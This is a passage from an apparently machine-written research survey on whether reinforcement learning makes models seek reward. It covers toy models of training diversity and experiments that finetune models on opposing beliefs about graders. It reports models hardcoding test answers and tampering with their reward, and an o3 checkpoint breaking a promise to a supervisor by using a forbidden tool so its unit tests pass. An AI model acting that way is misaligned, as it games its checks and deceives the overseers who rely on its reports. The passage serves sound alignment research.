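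Suppose the network is recurrent, receives a history of its pulls and payouts, and trains on many games in which the levers sometimes swap. After training, we freeze its parameters and swap the levers again. The network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other one, without any gradient step.

We can calculate when the network should switch levers. Suppose the better lever gives a reward on 80% of pulls and the worse one on 20%, and past pulls make it 99% likely that left is better. An unrewarded pull on the left is four times as likely if left is the worse lever (80% against 20%), so each one multiplies the odds that right is better by four. If we ignore further swaps, those odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 64 to 99 after three unrewarded pulls, a probability of 39%. After the fourth they are 256 to 99, or 72%, so the network should now pull right. A network that has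 learned to do this acts as if it used a model of the levers to get as much reward as possible, although the algorithm that trained it has no such model.

Gwern's example counts against the claim itself, within the scope that Turner set. It shows that one can't infer from a model-free training method that the trained policy won't pursue reward. It is less clear whether the network is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because the game has no task apart from getting payouts. If a lamp lit up with every payout, and the network could see both, training would reinforce following the lamp as much as following the payouts. An ordinary program could also produce the same behaviour with a rule such as "change levers after four failures in a row". Gwern makes this point about a similar rule.

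The network had to use information about reward because nothing else showed which lever was better. The network without inputs could have earned full reward in a game where the left lever always gave the reward. Whether training produces a policy that responds to reward can therefore depend more on the range of training tasks than on the algorithm.

### Systems that search

Some systems are designed to plan. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network estimates how good a position is, and the search explores possible continuations, favouring moves with a high estimated value and moves it has examined less. AlphaZero is rewarded only for the result of the game.

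Suppose the program is ahead at Go and has two possible moves. One wins 95% of the time, by half a point, and the other wins 85% of the time, by 20 points. If the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first move has an expected reward of 0.9 and the second 0.7, so the program plays the first despite the smaller margin. Gwern cites this behavior, which people noticed in Go and chess programs of this kind, as evidence that the programs optimize reward and not a rough substitute such as capturing territory.

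Turner disagreed even about AlphaZero. Most of the positions at which its search stops are unfinished games, and the network that evaluates them might have learned to give high values to something that only correlated with winning. Gwern answered that a deeper search reaches more finished games, which are scored directly by the rules, so the network's errors stop mattering. Gwern is right about unlimited search, but with the amount of search a real program can do, whether AlphaZero pursues winning itself depends on how good the network's estimates are. Either way, AlphaZero differs from the robot with the button because it searches through a model of Go, which has no move that changes the number stored in the training computer.

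Developers can also put a search around a language model, for example by generating 16 answers to each question and returning the one that a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, scores highest. The combined system then optimizes the predicted rating, whether or not the language model itself does. These cases of explicit search don't affect Turner's claim about model-free policies, but they show that the claim doesn't hold for reinforcement learning or finished AI products in general.

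### Models that already know about reward

The 2022 essay relied on the fact that a robot trained from scratch begins with no concept of reward. Turner asked why a young agent in a room with blue walls would think "putting this away will lead to reward" any more than "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue". Training would reinforce both thoughts equally if they occurred, but the agent would have no particular reason to think either one.

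A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and cheating before it receives its first reward. That text may also include many stories in which clever AI systems try to maximize reward, and the model may imitate them. Turner accepted in 2025 that this undermined the earlier argument, and now considers direct reward optimization more likely than in 2022. One reason Turner gives is that developers could probably produce it just by telling a model to prioritize reward.

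Pretraining can raise the starting share of grader-focused reasoning in the mixture from almost nothing to a level where training will sample it. That removes the main obstacle to Christiano's argument, but the share will grow only if this reasoning also earns more reward than the alternatives. If a model already solves a task properly and the grader checks it well, thinking about the grader earns no extra reward.

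### Why Turner thinks cheating on tests doesn't refute the claim

As language models trained by reinforcement learning became better at programming, they began to cheat. Asked to write a function that sorts a list, a model might look up the function's five tests and write a program that returns the five expected answers. People call this reward hacking, and many asked Turner whether it showed that reward was the optimization target after all.

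Turner replied that the term has two meanings. Since 2016, researchers have used it both for tampering with the reward signal and for finding unintended ways to earn reward, which is also called specification gaming. The model with the five stored answers passed its tests in an unintended way. A reward optimizer would prefer to overwrite the score that the training program stores for it, even if every test failed. According to Turner, nearly all observed cheating is specification gaming, which the essay did not address. If the model was rewarded whenever the tests passed, training strengthened whatever made them pass.

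As direct evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in far fewer than 1% of trials. This fits the claim, but a model can pursue a high score without treating tampering as a good way to get it, so the result is weak evidence about reward optimizers that don't tamper. Turner acknowledges that no reliable test for them existed at the time.

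Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward. If it writes "to get higher reward, I should do this", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tries to separate such motives by changing what models believe about their graders.

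Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. A system would count against this prediction if it chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, interfered with the reward signal itself, and had acquired the tendency without explicit instructions or demonstrations.

This defence protects the original claim by keeping it narrow. Suppose a model stores the five answers because it believes the grader runs only those five tests. It is reward-seeking in the ordinary sense, because it acts on what it thinks the grader favours, but it may have no interest in overwriting its score. Most users never give a model access to a reward signal, so they would see little difference between this model and a reward optimizer. The distinction matters more to developers. Better tests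 would remove the first model's reason to cheat, but with a reward optimizer, developers would also need to protect the computer that stores the score.

### What remains of the selection theorems

Turner's argument shows that a policy doesn't necessarily aim at high reward just because training selected it for high reward, although people often draw that inference from selection theorems. In the robot's training, reward went along with tidy floors, full bins and a pleased developer. A policy that pursued any of these could have earned the same score, so the score isn't evidence that the policy's goal was reward in particular. The coherence theorems don't identify the goal either, because they show at most that some utility function describes the policy's choices. Nor does Krakovna and Kramar's set of training-compatible goals, since reward is only one of its members.

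Results about abilities don't depend on this inference. Nayebi's memory theorem implies that the robot at the sticky door must remember whether it saw oil or rain to bet well. This holds whether the robot wants the door to open, wants reward, or wants nothing and runs on habit, because the proof uses reward only to measure how well the robot does.

Low regret can imply that a policy is a reward optimizer if some tasks make it choose between reward and other behavior. Suppose 90% of the tasks are ordinary tidying, and in the other 10% the robot can either tidy for a reward of 0 or press the button for a reward of 1. A robot that always tidies has an average normalized regret of 10%. To get below 5%, it must press the button in more than half of the tasks that offer it, and to have zero regret it must press every time. This conclusion doesn't apply to Turner's robot because its training contained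 no such tasks.

Developers try to keep tasks like these out of training, but milder ones get in whenever the grader marks a wrong answer as correct. The range of tasks may also matter. Turner noted in 2022 that if an agent trains on everything from mazes to sonnets, every task could reinforce thinking about reward, while only the mazes would reinforce a habit that is useful only in mazes.

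## When training across many environments favours reward-seeking

The obvious way to meet the conditions of a selection theorem is to train a network on more kinds of environment, which may also make reward-seeking more likely. Thinking about reward can help with every task, as in Turner's example of mazes and sonnets.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) generalise this argument in their behavioral selection model, which describes a network's behaviour in terms of cognitive patterns. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes their definition of a pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences what the AI does. A pattern's influence is how far the AI's actions depend on it. For example, a pattern that moves a robot's arm towards any wrapper in view has a lot of influence in a messy room and none in an empty one.

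The model predicts a pattern's final influence from how likely the pattern was before training and how much the resulting behaviour causes training to strengthen it. This works like updating a prior probability on evidence. The same two factors determined how soon the grader-focused strategy took over in the earlier mixture. The model does not imply that the network contains a separate part for each pattern.

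Training on varied environments changes which patterns keep earning reward. For example, moving the coin in a few training levels made the CoinRun agent much less likely to run past it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that varied training may not work against reward-seeking. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also gets full reward in the new environments, so adding them creates no training pressure against it.

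### The toy model

*Physics of RL* (2026) expresses the argument in equations. It divides a network's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about reward and those that don't. For each environment, it tracks the share of attempts that include this reasoning and the success rate of each group. The success rate of attempts without this reasoning depends on a "local" skill specific to the environment.

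Each of the three quantities has a learnability, which is how fast it responds to training. Each also transfers, so an improvement in one environment produces a smaller one elsewhere. A skill improves only when an attempt uses it, and both skills can eventually become perfect.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and spreads before the local skill catches up, or if it starts out equally successful and improves faster. If the local skill catches up first, both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, and training stops favouring either.

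A reduced version shows what happens when there are more environments. Suppose attempts with reward-seeking reasoning always succeed, while the others succeed half the time at first. Let p be the share of attempts with this reasoning and g the gap between the two success rates, which starts at 0.5. With the plain policy gradient,

dp/dt = a · p²(1 − p)² · g

dg/dt = −c · (1 − p) · g

where a is the learnability of the reasoning and c that of the local skill. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, and integrating until the gap has closed gives

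F(p_end) − F(p_start) = (a/c) · 0.5, where F(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p

So the result depends on the starting share and on the ratio a/c. Suppose that a and c are equal in a single environment, that the local skills don't transfer at all, and that each further environment increases a by half its original value. With N environments, a/c is then (N + 1)/2. The table gives the number of environments at which reward-seeking ends up in half of all attempts.

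| Starting share of reward-seeking | Ratio a/c needed | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 40 |
| 1% | 205 | 410 |
| 0.1% | 2,010 | 4,020 |

Making the reasoning ten times rarer raises the number of environments needed about tenfold, which is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* reports such a line for its own model and calls the threshold number of environments the critical diversity.

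The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that local skills don't transfer between environments. If each further environment also adds 5% to c, a/c never exceeds 10, however many environments there are, and reward-seeking that starts at 10% never reaches half of all attempts. If the local skills transfer as well as the reasoning does, adding environments speeds up both equally and the final share doesn't change.

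*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ in their starting skills and learnabilities, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again increased with the number of environments, provided it had an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. It treats reward-seeking as a single property that an attempt either has or lacks, and it adds up transfer from different environments without allowing for interactions between them. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a network that does think about reward. In practice, a model that has learned to write good code can use that ability to please a grader. *Physics of RL* says that allowing for this would make reward-seeking win more easily.

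A commenter on the post objected that the model includes no penalty for learning a skill. If reasoning about the grader leads the network only to the conclusion that it should do the task well, the network still needs the local skill and gains nothing from the reasoning. With a penalty, training should drop the reasoning in such cases. If the reasoning replaces hundreds of separate skills, a penalty would make training favour it even more strongly.

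The same commenter noted that a skill such as arithmetic can be general without having anything to do with reward. The toy model leaves out such skills, because it compares reward-seeking only with local ones. Working out what the user wants is also useful in nearly every environment, and it probably transfers about as well as working out what the grader rewards. Training across more environments therefore does little to favour one over the other. That depends more on how common each was at the start and how often the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, as in Christiano's argument about imperfect graders.

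Variety therefore gives a reason to expect general strategies, and reward-seeking is only one of them. Training on more graded environments could still favour reward-seeking indirectly. If each environment has a 1% chance of containing a grader that a model can exploit, the chance of at least one such grader is about 10% in a set of ten environments and 95% in a set of 300. The average share of flawed graders stays at 1%, but the larger set is much more likely to give reward-seeking its first clear advantage.

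Some evidence suggests that the transfer in the toy model also happens in real networks. In the text game with the locked chest, the habit of switching tools usually spread to all nine rules or to none. But that habit was simply the right way to play, and the networks were small.

### The same amount of training on more environments

In *Physics of RL*, training runs on all environments in parallel until nothing changes, so adding environments also adds training. Developers usually have a fixed training budget to divide among environments.

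Trait Selection Decomposition is a framework for measuring the training pressures in this case. Apollo Research published it on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its measurements should help developers act on the cause of an unwanted trait, whereas the Price equation gives the size of a change but doesn't identify the pressure behind it. The researchers argue that discussion of these questions has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, which are hard to compare. They checked the framework in experiments on several reinforcement learning pipelines and on models of different sizes.

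It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. To see why the budget matters, suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts in total. A local skill starts with a failure rate of 50%, which halves with every 100 attempts in its own environment. A general strategy also starts at 50%, but its failure rate halves with every 1,000 attempts in any environment.

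| Environments | Attempts in each | Failure rate, local skill | Failure rate, general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 100 | 25% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47% | 0.05% |

The local skill is ten times as easy to learn, but with 1,000 environments it hardly gets any practice. The general strategy then has an advantage of 47 percentage points, although nobody has trained it any more than before. (The calculation gives each approach all 10,000 attempts. In a real run they would share them.)

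This prediction is partly encouraging for selection theorems. A network that has learned a separate trick for each environment could easily fail on the rest of a theorem's task family, so pressure towards general strategies makes the bridging premise more plausible. But the general strategy may not be the one the developer wants.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader acts the same as one that tries to satisfy its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders, and measured reward-seeking by how much the models' behaviour depended on those beliefs.

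Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to give the model beliefs about what the grader prefers. A language model writes thousands of memos, articles and transcripts that treat a false claim as an established fact, and the researchers train the model they are testing to predict this text. The documents describe only what graders and other parties prefer. None shows an AI acting on those preferences, since the tested model could then just imitate it. The researchers didn't write the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may take it for a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and submitted the code that the user preferred.

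An early version of the experiment, which taught models about one party at a time, didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want people to follow EU law, so it adopted the style. A model that learns a grader's preference could likewise infer that users share it.

The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. The researchers make two copies of a model. The first learns that the grader wants double quotation marks in Python code and the developer wants single ones, and the second learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. Then both copies do the same coding tasks, with no mention of either preference. If R₁ and R₂ are how often the first and second copies use double quotation marks, the measure is

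gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

With rates of 80% and 30%, for example, the gap is 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23. A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader, and a gap of zero means swapping the beliefs made no difference. The logarithms adjust for features that are very common or very rare, whose rates have little room to change.

The main tests used three style choices with no right answer: which quotation marks to use, which of two ways to build a list, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. Besides the grader, the parties were the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The researchers included the law as a control because they had little reason to expect it to affect a model's code.

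To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurements always showed each version favouring the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. They attribute this to weak training and note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader beforehand. The user-trained version still leaned more towards users than the original model did. The method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which party the model puts first.

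### Results from the o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, or 144 copies in all.

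Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. This comparison is the best part of the design, because those gaps should also have grown if the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents or more inclined to obey anyone the documents described.

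The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on two other sets. The remaining ten sets involved ethical choices, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, though the researchers scored only code style. They included these ten because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average is therefore weighted towards situations where the effect should be strong, and the effect might be weaker in ordinary programming.

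The promise task also gave the most striking result about honesty. In it, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. This time the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

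| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. The gap came mostly from how well it behaved when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, when it was also more honest than the early checkpoint. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed about the grader, but the figures don't show that it had become less honest in general.

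In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure regardless of the result. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model kept a promise not to use the tool. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

Such transcripts are a poor way to track the change over time. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint both reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting these remarks alone would miss most of the difference that the finetuned copies revealed.

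Low regret on graded tasks shows a developer only how the late checkpoint behaves when tasks appear to it to be graded. The same network could have much higher regret on tasks that appear ungraded. A selection theorem's task family would therefore have to include both kinds of task.

### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained for reward hacking. Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other, and Meinke (2026) gives an example of each case in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. In a well-known experiment, a simulated boat learned to go round in circles collecting points. This was reward hacking, but the boat had no concept of reward to seek. A model that considers faking its test results, and decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

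The modified gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, against 33 for the original. Its training had not included the style choices used in this test, so learning to cheat had made the model more responsive to graders in general, rather than just teaching it one trick, such as skipping difficult tests.

Both numbers come from a single style choice, how to build a list, on the short Python tasks. On the same test, a version of Kimi K2.5 that had also learned to cheat moved from 2 to 15 points. That shift is in the same direction but much smaller, and it still leaves Kimi well below an unmodified gpt-oss-120b. Initial differences between models seem to matter at least as much as the training to cheat.

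Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A reader's comment on the post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's assessment that the changes were mainly superficial. The model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. A representation of the grader can therefore affect what a model does without controlling its most important choices.

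### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. The project, part of a course on AI safety research, compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks decide whether an answer is right.

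Both designs centre on synthetic documents about a grader and a rival party, but they compare different checkpoints. The four o3 checkpoints come from within one reinforcement learning run by a leading developer, which included no safety training. The Olmo comparison has a cleaner starting point because its first checkpoint predates RLVR. However, Olmo 3 is probably a much smaller model that went through far less reinforcement learning, so training had fewer chances to produce and reinforce reward-seeking.

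Olmo's earlier training may also matter. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often the model remarks that it may be taking a test. These remarks were rare in pretraining (about 1%), rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply in a stage where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with RLVR. If thoughts about graders follow a similar course, the stage before RLVR had nearly removed them, and RLVR began with what the toy model would count as a low share.

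A third possibility is that the documents didn't have the intended effect. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the team behind the o3 study warns that a model trained too little on the documents can state the grader's preference when asked, but is unlikely to think of it during a task. This failure was more common on hard or agentic tasks. Such a model gives the same null result as one that doesn't care about the grader's preference. Too much training makes the model produce text in the style of the documents instead of doing its work.

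The vigji project published its finetuned weights as adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model, whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's parameters. This alone is unlikely to explain the different results, since Højmark and colleagues also used adapters for gpt-oss-120b and found a clear preference for the grader.

The Olmo result counts against a simple rule that any reinforcement learning with automatic checks produces reward-seeking, though it doesn't refute the o3 result. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, wrote in December 2026 that models have become "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That is too strong, given Olmo's null result and the small effect in Kimi. Olmo's weights, documents and outputs are public, so other researchers can check whether the model recalled what it had learned. They can't do the same with the o3 checkpoints, although Apollo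 Research has released its documents.

A more general weakness is that the researchers draw conclusions about an original model from finetuned copies of it, and the finetuning may change more than the intended belief. When the team taught Kimi K2.5 that it would lose knowledge if it scored too well on a test, the model sometimes did badly because it thought it had already lost the knowledge and was no longer clever enough. Comparing copies trained on opposite beliefs cancels side effects that both share, but not those that affect only one. The team hasn't yet compared the original and finetuned models broadly on unrelated tasks.

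### Variety and amount of training

None of the comparisons between checkpoints tests whether variety favours reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compare the late o3 checkpoint with an early one that had less training, not with one that had equal training on fewer kinds of environment. Their result fits the idea that a varied run gradually favours a general strategy, but would fit equally well if the same few environments had rewarded attention to graders all along.

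The same is true of Olmo 3 with and without RLVR. Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 comes closer to isolating the amount of training. Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data, and mentions of being tested were about twice as frequent in its outputs, so more training was enough to produce that change. Noticing a test is not the same as acting to please its grader, though. The models trained to cheat differ in which behaviour earned reward, rather than in the variety or amount of training.

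This last difference could be the main cause. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that whenever a model sees a conflict between what its grader rewards and what its developers intend, and chooses the reward, training strengthens that priority. If so, reward-seeking should grow faster with more such conflicts, even in a single environment. The paper proposes testing this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that its developers want it to pursue the reward, so that it no longer learns to disregard their intentions. The paper predicts that this will slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, because no grader can reward a model for not trying to get a high reward.

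So the claim that varied environments favour reward-seeking rests on the equations and simulations in *Physics of RL* and on the prediction from Trait Selection Decomposition. *Physics of RL* outlines an experiment that could test it on language models. Researchers would first choose environments where reasoning about reward gives an advantage, and fine-tune a model to reason this way often enough for training to sample it. They would then train on each environment separately and measure how well the reasoning and the other skills transfer to the rest. Finally, they would train on larger and larger sets of environments to see whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting share when the set is larger.

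Every run would need the same total number of attempts, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training. The graders would also have to be equally accurate in every set, because otherwise a larger set might favour reward-seeking only by including more grading mistakes. It would help if the model could also learn another general strategy, such as reasoning about what the user wants. If reward-seeking grew with the number of environments while this alternative did not, variety would be favouring reward-seeking in particular. If both grew at the expense of skills specific to one environment, the experiment would support only the weaker claim that variety favours general strategies.
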